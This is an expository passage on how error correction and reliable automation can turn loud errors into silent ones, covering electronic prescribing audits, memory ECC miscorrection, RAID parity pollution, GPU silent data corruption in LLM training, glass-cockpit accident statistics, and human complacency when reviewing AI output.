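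Doctors using MedChart mostly built their orders item by item and made 38 selection errors per 100 admissions, while doctors using Cerner mostly chose ready-made orders and made 22. But a mistake in a ready-made order can reach every patient whose doctor selects it. The researchers found mistakes in eight of these orders, despite the hospital's rigorous review.

Some selection errors are easier to catch than others. More than half of the selection errors in MedChart involved a strength that did not fit the dose, such as an 80 mg oxycodone tablet for a 50 mg dose. A nurse holding the tablet may notice the mismatch, and a program could check the arithmetic. An order for the wrong drug may contain no such mismatch. A University of Leeds teaching page gives the example of a doctor selecting bisacodyl, a laxative, instead of bisoprolol, a heart medicine.

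Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that even an audit will miss a wrong drug if it is plausible for the patient, so the Sydney figures leave out some of the errors that are hardest to detect. Counts also depend heavily on the method. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* reports that system-related errors make up from 1.2% to 34.8% of all errors across studies.

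### What staff noticed and reported

The auditors in Sydney also checked each record for signs that somebody had already spotted the error. They found them for 66 of the 493 system-related errors, or 13%. Staff had caught 3 of the 11 serious ones. A nurse stopped an order to give a salt solution by epidural, into the space around the spinal cord, instead of into a vein. But nobody on the ward seems to have noticed an order to inject a stomach medicine into a joint. A miss rate of 87% would score 10 for detection on both of the probability scales described earlier.

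Without a catch rate for procedural errors, we can't tell whether the total number of undetected errors rose or fell. If staff missed 87% of all clinical errors both before and after the change, the 37 additional clinical errors per 100 admissions would add about 32 undetected ones. The systems also removed 278 procedural errors, but this would offset the increase only if staff had been missing more than about one in nine of them. That is possible, since a busy nurse may guess at an unclear order instead of calling.

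Hospitals usually learn about errors from incident reports that staff file. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared such reports with an audit of 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison at two Australian children's hospitals.

| Prescribing errors | Found at audit | Noticed by staff | Reported |
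|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, likely to cause harm | 539 | 118 (22%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Children, potentially serious | 2,224 | 580 (26%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Children, actually caused harm | 40 | 7 (18%) | 4 (10%) |

The middle column is the closest these studies come to measuring detection directly, though its figures may be somewhat too low. ISQua's *What are incident reports telling us?*, a healthcare quality society's summary of the adult study, points out that staff may have noticed some errors without recording that they had. The low figure for harmful errors is partly expected, because an error that someone catches in time often does no harm.

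An FMEA team that took its occurrence scores from the adult hospitals' incident reports would have underestimated the frequency of these errors by a factor of 77. The team also could not have used the reports to compare the hospitals, because the hospital with more reports had fewer errors at audit. When researchers watched nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine, they found at least one clinical error in 27% of them and could not match any of these errors to an incident report.

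Neither comparison shows whether staff notice less once a computer has printed the order. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, tested this at a children's hospital that introduced electronic prescribing ward by ward, in random order. The share of clinical errors that staff noticed rose from 9.3% on paper to 15.4% in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing and 17.3% a year later. Part of the rise may come from better records, if a computer keeps corrections that a paper chart would not show.

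Based on these percentages and the unadjusted error rates, undetected clinical errors in this hospital rose from about 13 per 100 orders on paper to about 15 in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing, then fell to just under 10 after a year.

### Later checks and harm to patients

The strongest argument for electronic prescribing is that it prevents far more errors than it creates. In the more detailed Sydney count, the systems prevented 299 errors of the old kinds per 100 admissions and introduced 78 new ones. Hospitals can also improve the software. After the study, the two hospitals moved common items to the top of long menus and corrected the eight faulty orders.

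Software can also check an order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and the normal dose range. This makes a quiet error loud, the reverse of conversion. At the MedChart hospital, which had alerts for duplicate treatments, duplicates not caused by the system itself fell by 70%, while the Cerner ward had no such fall. But allergy and interaction alerts brought no clear improvement. On ward rounds, senior doctors often made the decisions while junior doctors typed them in and ignored most of the alerts. One doctor overrode a warning that the steroid methylprednisolone comes in two forms, and ordered an intravenous injection of the oily form, which must never be given that way.

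The children's hospital had dose limits, dose calculators and interaction alerts from the start, but potentially harmful errors rose by 62% in the first 70 days. After a year, clinical errors were 36% below the paper level and dose errors were 21% below it, but potentially harmful errors had only returned to about the paper level. Duplicate treatments were still 48% more common than on paper. Doctors correcting an order sometimes entered a new one and forgot to stop the old one, which left both active.

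The improvement may not last without further work. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, which followed prescribing for children, reports 1.49 technology-related errors per 100 orders just after the change, 0.87 a year later and 1.11 after four years. The four-year rate was not significantly different from the first.

These findings do not establish whether patients came to less harm. The 2012 study rated the potential harm of each error rather than the actual harm. It also did not assign wards at random, and only one of its two hospitals had controls. At the children's hospital, a panel of clinicians looked for actual harm and linked it to 1.45 errors per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing. There were only 40 harmful errors in all, too few to tell whether the true rate rose or fell.

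The panel had to work from patients' records and generally assumed there was no harm if none was documented. Staff rarely order tests or extra monitoring for an error they have not noticed, so harm from undetected errors is the most likely to be missing from the records. The researchers did not have the resources to repeat the review a year later, when the error rate had fallen.

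## Error correction and silent corruption in computer hardware

A computer that finds a damaged value in its memory has nowhere else to get the original, so engineers store extra bits from which it can work out what the value was. The repair is automatic and nearly always right, but when it is wrong, the result looks exactly like good data.

Other errors occur where hardware has no extra bits to check, such as in arithmetic circuits. Engineers call both kinds silent data corruption, meaning that hardware stores or computes a wrong value without signaling an error.

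### Repairing a flipped bit

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to data so that a decoder can locate an error and undo it. The 7-bit Hamming code protects four data bits, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in a group of four positions:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
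- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

When the computer reads the seven bits, the decoder counts the 1s in each group again. A check fails if its group has an odd number of 1s, and the numbers of the failed checks add up to the position of the flipped bit. For example, if bit 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail, so the decoder flips bit 5 back.

Now suppose that two bits flip. The memory holds the codeword 0000000, which stands for the data 0000, and flipping bits 1 and 2 turns it into 1100000. Checks 1 and 2 fail and check 4 passes, so the decoder places the error at position 3 and flips that bit too. The result is 1110000, a valid codeword that passes all three checks but stands for the data 1000. The decoder returns this wrong data without raising an alarm.

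This is a miscorrection. Both flips were in check bits, so the four data bits were intact until the decoder's repair flipped one of them. In the 7-bit code, any two flips cause the decoder to flip a third bit.

Engineers solve this problem by adding an eighth bit, a parity bit that makes the total number of 1s even. A single flip makes the total odd, but two flips leave it even. In the example, the memory now holds 11000000. The checks still point to position 3, but the total is even, which a single flip could not produce, so the decoder reports an uncorrectable error and does not change bit 3. Three flips still go undetected, because they make the total odd and the decoder treats them as one.

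The table compares four ways of storing four bits of data, assuming each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. That rate is invented and far higher than in real memory.

| Method | Reported errors per billion reads | Silent errors per billion reads |
|---|---|---|
| No check bits | 0 | 4 million |
| Hamming code, detection only | 7 million | 7 |
| Hamming code, correction | 0 | 21,000 |
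| Hamming code with eighth bit, correction | 28,000 | 56 |

Correction removes more than 99% of the silent errors that would occur with no check bits. But if the computer had used the same seven bits only to detect errors, there would have been 7 silent errors instead of 21,000. Compared with detection alone, correction is a case of conversion, since it turns 0.3% of the reported errors into silent ones. Designers usually accept this because a machine that only detects errors would have to stop or find another copy of the data 7 million times. The eighth bit provides most of the benefit of both methods.

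### Memory chips that hide their corrections

DRAM, the main memory in most computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. As manufacturers fit more cells on a chip, more cells fail. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)*, by Patel, Kim and colleagues (2020), describes how manufacturers responded by building single-error correction into the chip itself, typically for 64 or 128 data bits at a time. The rest of the machine receives only the resulting data, with no signal that the chip corrected an error or which checks failed. Manufacturers also keep the exact code a trade secret.

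Servers often have a second code outside the chip, and the two can interfere. Suppose the outer code can correct one flip and report two. If two bits flip inside the chip and its decoder flips a third, the outer code may receive three wrong bits and miss an error it would have reported if the chip had done nothing. Patel and colleagues conclude that engineers must design the two codes together, which is difficult when one is secret.

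*HARP* (Patel, Oliveira and Mutlu, 2021) divides the errors that come out of such a chip into direct and indirect ones. A direct error is a flipped data bit that the decoder failed to repair, and an indirect error is a good bit that the decoder flipped. A single-error-correcting code can add only one indirect error at a time, but that error's position depends on which combination of cells has failed. With n weak cells, errors can therefore appear in up to 2^n − 1 positions, which is 3 for two weak cells, 15 for four and 255 for eight.

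Many of these positions are also harder to find because they fail only when a particular combination of cells fails. Without the built-in correction, ten rounds of testing would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding a cell that fails half the time. With it, a position that passes every round may still fail later, when a combination of cells that did not occur during testing fails.

The BEER method uses miscorrections to work out the hidden code. The researchers stopped refreshing the charge in the cells (for several minutes at 80°C in one setting) so that some charged cells lost it. Empty cells cannot fail this way, so if one read as charged, the decoder must have flipped it. A program could then calculate the code from the pattern of these flips. The team applied the method to 80 chips from three manufacturers but had no official designs to compare the results with. According to the *HARP*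 simulations, knowing the code was still not enough to find every weak cell, because a tester also needs to see the errors before the chip corrects them.

### Good parity overwritten to match bad data

Disk arrays use similar redundancy. In many RAID systems, several disks hold data and another holds parity, which the computer calculates from the matching blocks on the data disks. If a disk fails, the computer can reconstruct its contents from the others. A maintenance program called a scrub regularly reads all the disks, recalculates the parity and compares it with the stored parity.

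For *Parity Lost and Parity Regained* (2008), Krioukov, Bairavasundaram and colleagues wrote a program that tried every sequence of reads, writes and scrubs after a single disk error. It found flaws in the protection schemes of all the real systems they examined. One flaw, which they named parity pollution, can be shown with single bits:

1. Three data disks hold 0, 1 and 1. The parity disk holds 0, so the number of 1s is even.
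2. The computer writes a 1 to the first disk and changes the parity to 1. The first disk reports success but never stores the new value.
3. The data disks still hold 0, 1 and 1, while the parity disk correctly holds 1. The parity is now the only trace of the new value.
4. A scrub finds that the data and the parity disagree. It cannot tell which is wrong, so it overwrites the parity with 0 to match the data.

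After the last step, all the disks agree and the new value is gone. An ordinary write to the other two disks can have the same effect if the computer recalculates the parity from the old value on the first disk.

In a basic array, the scrub makes no difference to this kind of error, because the user would have received the old value anyway. With typical error rates, Krioukov and colleagues put the chance of corrupt data at 0.602% with or without scrubs. The scrub does harm once the system can detect the old value. One way to detect it is to store a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, in a separate parent block such as the record that lists a file's contents. When the user reads the old value, the checksum doesn't match, so the computer tries to rebuild the right value from parity. If a scrub has already overwritten the parity, the computer can only report that the data is lost.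 The estimated chance of such a loss was 0.153% without scrubs and 0.486% with them.

Operators still have reason to scrub, because scrubs reduce the danger of a second disk error and the calculation allowed for only one. The result suggests that a repair program should verify the data before changing the parity to match it. In the model, the problem disappeared when each block also carried a version number and a record of where it belonged.

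Storing the checksum next to the data gave a failure rate of 0.041%, about a twelfth of the parent checksum's rate, but those failures were silent. If the disk fails to store an update, the old data and its old checksum still match. The parent checksum reported every failure. On these estimates, storing the checksum next to the data is better only if a silent error does less than about 12 times the harm of a reported loss.

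These results come from a model, but programmers have met a similar problem in practice. In *Btrfs scrub sometime recalculate wrong parity in raid5*, an exchange about a bug in the Linux file system Btrfs, Murphy (2016) summarized a report that a scrub had used good parity to repair damaged data and then overwritten the good parity with bad.

### Processors that give wrong answers

Error-correcting codes protect a value only after the computer has produced it. If a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product with check bits that match it, so every later check passes. The next program uses the product as if it were correct, much as an AI agent may use a corrupted value from a software tool.

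*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, and that Facebook was seeing a similar rate. A mercurial core is a processing unit on a chip that occasionally miscalculates but otherwise seems fine. The paper attributed the errors to minor manufacturing defects. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) described Facebook's tests for such errors on hundreds of thousands of machines. The processors' own error reporting did not capture the errors, which could cause data loss and take engineers months to trace.

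Meta has put the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, compared with a historical rate of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. These figures count faulty devices, not wrong results, and faulty devices differ enormously in how often they fail. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, repeated the work that had exposed defective graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs.

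### Silent errors in AI training

Companies train large language models on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, so even rare faults turn up regularly. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption, caused by 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days. The paper cites similar figures from Google and Meta. Google has reported an incident every one to two weeks. Meta's training run on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, and Meta attributed 1.4% of these failures to silent corruption, or about one every eight days.

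The companies counted different things, however. Meta's figure covers failures that somebody noticed, while only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents led to an observable training failure. A company that waited for such failures would have missed the other 15.

Engineers also watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. A sudden jump can signal corruption, but its size is a poor guide to the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately corrupted calculations in two small language models during training. Most faults in the forward calculation, where the model makes its predictions, caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first but left the largest error at the end. The faults were injected at a much higher rate than real hardware would produce.

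For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of that work, a model's parameters can drift badly while its loss curve looks normal.

### Errors that correction created and errors it left behind

Error correction did create some of the silent errors in memory and storage, since the decoder flipped a good bit and the scrub destroyed good parity. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) traces the processor errors instead to faults in logic circuits that have no error correction. Lei and colleagues found no silent errors in the communication links between GPUs, and suggest that this is because the links have several layers of error checking while the arithmetic circuits have few. Protection seems to have removed the memory and communication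 errors but not the arithmetic errors.

Correction may still have contributed indirectly. Patel and colleagues note that it allows manufacturers to pack memory more densely "while maintaining the appearance of a reliable memory chip". If manufacturers ship weaker cells as a result, they lose some of the benefit, because double flips increase with the square of the flip rate. In the invented example, if cells flipped about 14 times as often, the corrected memory would have 4 million silent errors, as many as the unprotected memory had with the original cells. The margin is much larger at realistic flip rates, but it shrinks as cells get worse.

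Because hardware errors are rare, people also check for them less. When training crashes or the loss jumps, engineers at ByteDance first suspect the software. In one case described by Zheng and colleagues, a GPU miscalculated while preparing data, and the program crashed several lines later with a message about mismatched sizes that pointed to correct code. Engineers often spent days or weeks on such bugs before they considered the hardware.

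### Ways to restore detection

Logging memory corrections is the simplest way to make them visible. If the same location keeps needing correction, it is one flip away from a miscorrection, and the log gives the operator a warning while the data is still correct. The *HARP* proposal has the chip provide its raw data bits during testing so that the memory controller can find weak cells. A second code in the controller then catches the remaining miscorrections and marks each affected bit for repair. In simulations by Patel and colleagues with cells that failed 75% of the time, HARP made it possible to repair all the errors 3.7 times as fast as the best existing method. Manufacturers would have to modify their chips slightly to provide the raw bits.

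Logs of memory corrections don't help find a faulty processor. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the number of ECC errors on a GPU and its silent errors, and they ruled out memory as the source of silent errors at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues found one exception there, in which a single flipped bit in GPU memory did not trigger the ECC.

An end-to-end checksum covers more of the system because the computer calculates it where the data originates and verifies it where the data is used, so it can reveal damage anywhere in between. The parent checksum in a disk array works this way, and a similar check exists for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI training. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The right answer is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The computer can find the same total separately by adding up each row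 of the matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and calculating 1 × 11 + 2 × 15. If the GPU returns (19, 23), its total is 42, so the computer can detect the error.

GPUs round their results during training, so checksums rarely match exactly. Lei and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the checksums from more precise intermediate values and repeating any suspicious calculation before reporting an error. They also compared the results of calculations that the training program already performs twice. The system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the multiplications. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the program that the system did not cover. Those methods could also have missed very rare faults, so the total number of faulty GPUs is unknown.

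Periodic tests were less effective. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests took hours and caught only two of eight machines with known faults, although earlier work had found that such tests catch about 70% of faulty machines. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict testing that all eight machines had passed before they entered service. That testing had already removed the faults that tests can find, so later tests were bound to seem less effective.

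Testing before deployment also misses faults that develop later. Of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, only 25% showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year into service. A faulty GPU may also pass most of the time. Lei's team ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU with a known fault and saw a deviation only once. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of catching the fault.

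Zheng's team had more success by repeating the actual training work. Their system splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares the results bit by bit. This works only if the training program gives identical results on healthy machines. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance and cut the time to find one from days to under an hour. But the engineers start this search only after something looks wrong, such as a crash or a jump in the loss, so an error that causes neither would not prompt them to look.

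## Pilots and other people checking reliable automation

Engineers at ByteDance suspect the hardware last because it is so seldom at fault. Anyone who supervises a reliable machine is in a similar position. Nearly every check finds nothing wrong, so the danger is that they will check less. Aviation accident records are hard to interpret on this point, and experiments provide better evidence.

### Light aircraft with digital displays

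In the early 2000s, manufacturers of light aircraft began replacing round dials with "glass cockpits", computer screens that combine the flight instruments and can show maps, weather and terrain. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light aircraft had them. The US National Transportation Safety Board tested whether the change had made flying safer. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the aviation regulator, reported no significant improvement.

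AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) summarizes the study, which covered single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006 and their accidents up to 2008. The table adds fatal accident figures from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* and hourly rates from Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*, which cover only 2006 and 2007.

| | Round dials | Glass cockpit |
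|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents | 141 | 125 |
| Fatal accidents | 23 (16%) | 39 (31%) |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.43 | 1.03 |

Glass-cockpit aircraft had fewer than half as many accidents per aircraft as those with conventional cockpits, but their accidents were twice as likely to be fatal. Glass cockpits seem to prevent minor errors but not serious ones.

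But people used the two groups of aircraft differently. Flying schools used the aircraft with dials more, and a larger share of those aircraft's accidents happened during takeoff and landing, when speeds are low and people usually survive. Pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft made longer trips and flew more often in cloud, where accidents are deadlier whatever the instruments. On training flights, the fatal accident rate was equally low in both groups.

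Weather does not explain the whole difference, because the glass-cockpit aircraft had higher fatal accident rates in clear weather too. Their pilots were also more experienced. But the numbers are small. The flight hours came from a survey with response rates of only 25% among owners of aircraft with dials and 33% among owners of glass-cockpit aircraft, according to Plane & Pilot.

*The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a larger study by Kenny, followed more than 20,000 aircraft built from 1996 to 2010 and found a different explanation. Glass cockpits had arrived at the same time as powerful new designs from Cirrus and Columbia, nearly all of which had them. These designs had a fatal accident rate more than 60% higher than the most comparable older models and accounted for 43 of the 59 fatal accidents in glass-cockpit aircraft. When Kenny compared aircraft of the same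 class, the differences between screens and dials were minimal, and among the older models, fatal accident rates were lower with screens. In every class, though, aircraft with screens had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and abandoned landings, almost the reverse of the NTSB's pattern. Kenny had no flight hours for individual models and used years in service instead, so differences in how much people flew could still distort the comparison.

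Neither study recorded what the pilots were looking at. Both count an accident the same way whether the pilot trusted a wrong reading or knowingly flew into a storm, so their figures can't show whether the screens made pilots check less.

The NTSB also described how the screens can change the form a failure takes. In an aircraft with dials, a blockage in the tube that measures airspeed would affect only the airspeed indicator. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, the pilot of a glass-cockpit aircraft lost the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings together. The display showed that the air data computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix it.

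### Monitoring while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) directly measured how well people check automation. Participants in a simulated flight steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults, and they had to notice when the system failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People could therefore monitor a machine well, but they watched it less when they had other tasks and its reliability stayed constant.

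The usual advice to keep a person "in the loop" should take into account what else that person has to do, because someone whose only job is to check may do well under conditions in which a pilot, nurse or office worker with other duties does badly.

### Why people miss rare targets

People with only one task still often miss errors that are very rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 1% of the images contained one, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

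Searchers miss rare targets for several reasons. They have to decide when to stop looking, and if there is nearly always nothing to find, stopping early is nearly always right. They also come to require stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses are slips, in which the searcher notices the target only after giving the usual answer. In later experiments, people who could correct their last response caught many of these mistakes. Some of the effect may therefore depend on how the task is set up, and an "undo" button could be a simple remedy.

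Results from a baggage-screening game suggest that the effect is much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Detection depended on how often each item appeared, not on how often illegal items appeared in general. A reviewer who often finds spelling mistakes in AI-written text could therefore still be poor at finding a rare wrong dose.

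The effect may also cause deaths in medicine. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20% to 30% and suggests that about half of these misses could occur because cancer is rare. People have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling radiologists to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much.

### When rarer errors are harder to catch

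A team that lowers the occurrence score on an FMEA worksheet often leaves the detection rating (D) unchanged. In the car designers' sample row, lower occurrence cut the RPN from 100 to 40. If the failure's rarity also made people worse at noticing it, raising D from 2 to 5, the RPN would return to 100.

The number of misses is usually less alarming than the miss rate. In 1,000 of the luggage images, a 7% miss rate on 500 tools means 35 missed tools, while a 30% miss rate on 10 tools means 3. Making the tools rarer greatly reduced the number missed, but 3 is still about four times the 0.7 that a team would have predicted by assuming the miss rate stayed at 7%.

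The damage from reduced checking is also limited. If a measure leaves fewer errors in total than used to get past the checks, fewer errors will go undetected, even if people stop checking altogether. In the invented example of reduced checking, 11 errors used to get past the reviewers, so a measure that left only 10 errors in total could not have increased the number that went undetected.

The risk is therefore greatest where the checks used to be excellent. Suppose an item in the baggage game appears in 1% of 100,000 bags and players miss 8% of these items, which makes 80 misses. If the item then appears in only 0.15% of bags and players miss 73%, they miss about 110. This is only an illustration, because it uses the cut-offs between the groups instead of average frequencies, and the game compared different items instead of making the same item rarer. But it shows that cutting the number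 of errors by 85% can fail to reduce the number that people miss.

A team could allow for this by rescoring detection whenever it lowers occurrence. It would be better to measure the catch rate again after the errors have been rare for some time, because reviewers may take longer than a week to lose the habit of looking.

### Fewer incidents to learn from

René Amalberti, a French specialist in aviation safety, argued in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001) that incident reports also become less useful to investigators as a system becomes very safe. In a less safe system, the same error may cause many small incidents before it causes a disaster, so investigators have time to find it. In a very safe one, Amalberti argued, accidents come from combinations of factors, none of which would cause even a serious incident by itself. Investigators who read reports about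 single errors are therefore unlikely to predict the next accident.

But the warnings may exist without anybody seeing or reporting them. Hospital staff in Sydney reported hardly any of the potentially harmful prescribing errors that auditors found. Hospitals are far less safe than airlines, so this example only partly answers Amalberti. ByteDance's GPUs are a better test, because silent corruption was very rare in them and automatic checks still found the incidents that caused no visible training failure. Better measurement can provide some of the evidence that reports no longer supply.

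The objection is weaker for the combinations that concerned Amalberti, because a checksum can show that a calculation is wrong but not that two harmless-looking changes will cause an accident when they occur together.

### People reviewing AI output

Suppose checking an AI answer takes five minutes and always finds any error. If one answer in ten is wrong, a reader spends an average of 50 minutes checking per error found. If one in a thousand is wrong, that rises to about 83 hours. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI becomes accurate enough. Not checking might be sensible when an answer matters little, but the habit may carry over to a contract or a prescription.

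Recent experiments have also looked at how people's checking changes when they think a machine made the error, and when they expect to be held accountable for missing it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the grade was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so finding the right grade required only simple arithmetic.

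When the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 points when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the average error was between 1.8 and 1.9 points with either label, and the difference between the labels could have been due to chance.

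The AI label therefore made teachers somewhat worse at correcting one kind of error, but seeing a wrong grade at all seems to have mattered more than who had supplied it. Accepting the grade of 5 unchanged would have meant an error of 3 points, and even when the grade came from a colleague, teachers ended up nearly 1.5 points from the right answer.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so the ratings might reflect the decision rather than explain it. The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

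Le and Kunz (2026, *When humans stop thinking*) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, the tendency to neglect checking AI output. In the first, participants played marketing agency employees who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were wrong. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on all orders when it applied only above $50. The researchers told one group to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told the other that a basic check was enough and no manager would review the posts.

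People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. Each point on the complacency scale was associated with 75% higher odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours. Complacency was not associated with accepting the two correct posts, so complacent people were not approving everything more readily.

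The experiments are weaker evidence that making people accountable would stop them accepting errors. In the first three, feeling accountable had no significant direct effect on acceptance, only an indirect one through the complacency ratings. The analysis also appears to use how accountable people said they felt rather than the group they were assigned to. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions.

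Another experiment agrees well with the flight simulation. Participants reviewed an AI-written refund request that did not mention that a charger was missing. The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complicated and participants had several other urgent tasks. It was not statistically significant in the other conditions.

Neither Goulas and colleagues nor Le and Kunz varied how often the AI was wrong, so their experiments show that people accept AI errors they could have caught, but not that people catch fewer of them as AI improves. The evidence for that prediction still comes mainly from experiments with luggage images and flight simulators. Checking a paragraph differs from searching an image because the reader may need to look up a fact, not just notice an object. The rarity of errors could matter less for readers who follow a fixed checking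 procedure, or more if they skip the procedure. Training can also make errors harder to catch without changing the error rate, if it makes wrong answers more persuasive.

### Keeping people alert

People do not always check less when errors become rarer. At the children's hospital that introduced electronic prescribing ward by ward, clinical errors were rarer a year after the change, and staff noticed a larger share of them. Better records may explain part of that increase.

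To keep baggage screeners alert, airports use software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners see threats much more often than passengers carry them, and they find out when they have missed one. The airport can also measure how often each screener catches the planted images. Real bombs are too rare for anyone to measure directly how the practice affects screeners' ability to catch them.

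In laboratory experiments, planting known targets and telling people whether they had found them reduced the low-prevalence effect. But when people searched for two kinds of rare target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the experimenters planted that kind. Planted guns may therefore do little to help a screener find an unfamiliar explosive.

A company could do the same with AI-written documents, and researchers already use planted errors to measure how well AI reviewers perform. The rarer the real errors are, the more extra reviewing it takes to catch each additional one. In an invented example, 10,000 documents contain 10 real errors, and reviewers catch 4. The company adds 190 documents with planted errors, so that about 2% of all the documents contain one, and the reviewers' catch rate for real errors rises to 60%. They now catch 6, which means reviewing 95 extra documents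 for each additional error caught. That would be reasonable for prescriptions but probably not for marketing posts. The planted errors also have to resemble the subtle errors that matter. If most of them are obvious, reviewers will get a reassuring score and learn to look for the wrong thing.

Warning people about AI errors takes less effort. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that gave biased advice. Of those who had been warned about AI errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. These figures don't measure how many errors each person caught. Participants who noticed errors also thought the AI was wrong more than a fifth of the time. A warning may be less convincing when the AI has been right for the last six months.

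Managers can also change what they hold people responsible for. In the last experiment by Le and Kunz, an AI-written letter rejected a warranty claim by blaming the customer's power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. Complacent participants were more inclined to use the letter when the company judged employees on whether they followed procedure, but complacency made no significant difference when it judged them on results. However, judging people on results works for quiet errors only if somebody eventually discovers them. If the customer accepts the letter and pays for the repair, the employee's record will show a claim settled without complaint.

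## AI-written code and proofs that pass automatic checks

Programmers learn of some errors immediately, while an employee who approves a faulty warranty letter may never find out. Before a program runs, a compiler translates it into a form the computer can execute, and in many languages the translation fails if parts of the program are incompatible. Researchers have used automatic checks like this to reduce errors in code written by language models, and stricter ones to check AI-written proofs.

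### Three ways a program can be wrong

Suppose a program is meant to print the average of a list of exam scores. If the code tries to divide a word by a number, the compiler rejects it and points to the line. If the list is empty, the program may crash because it divides by zero. If the program divides by the number of students enrolled instead of the number who sat the exam, it prints a believable average that is too low.

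The compile error is loud every time because the compiler examines the whole program. The crash is also loud, but only once somebody supplies an empty list, which could take months. The low average is a quiet failure caused by what programmers call a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

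### Blocking type errors as the model writes

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) prevented compile errors in TypeScript, a language in which every value has a type, such as number or text. About 94% of the compile errors in their models' code were type errors, and the other 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

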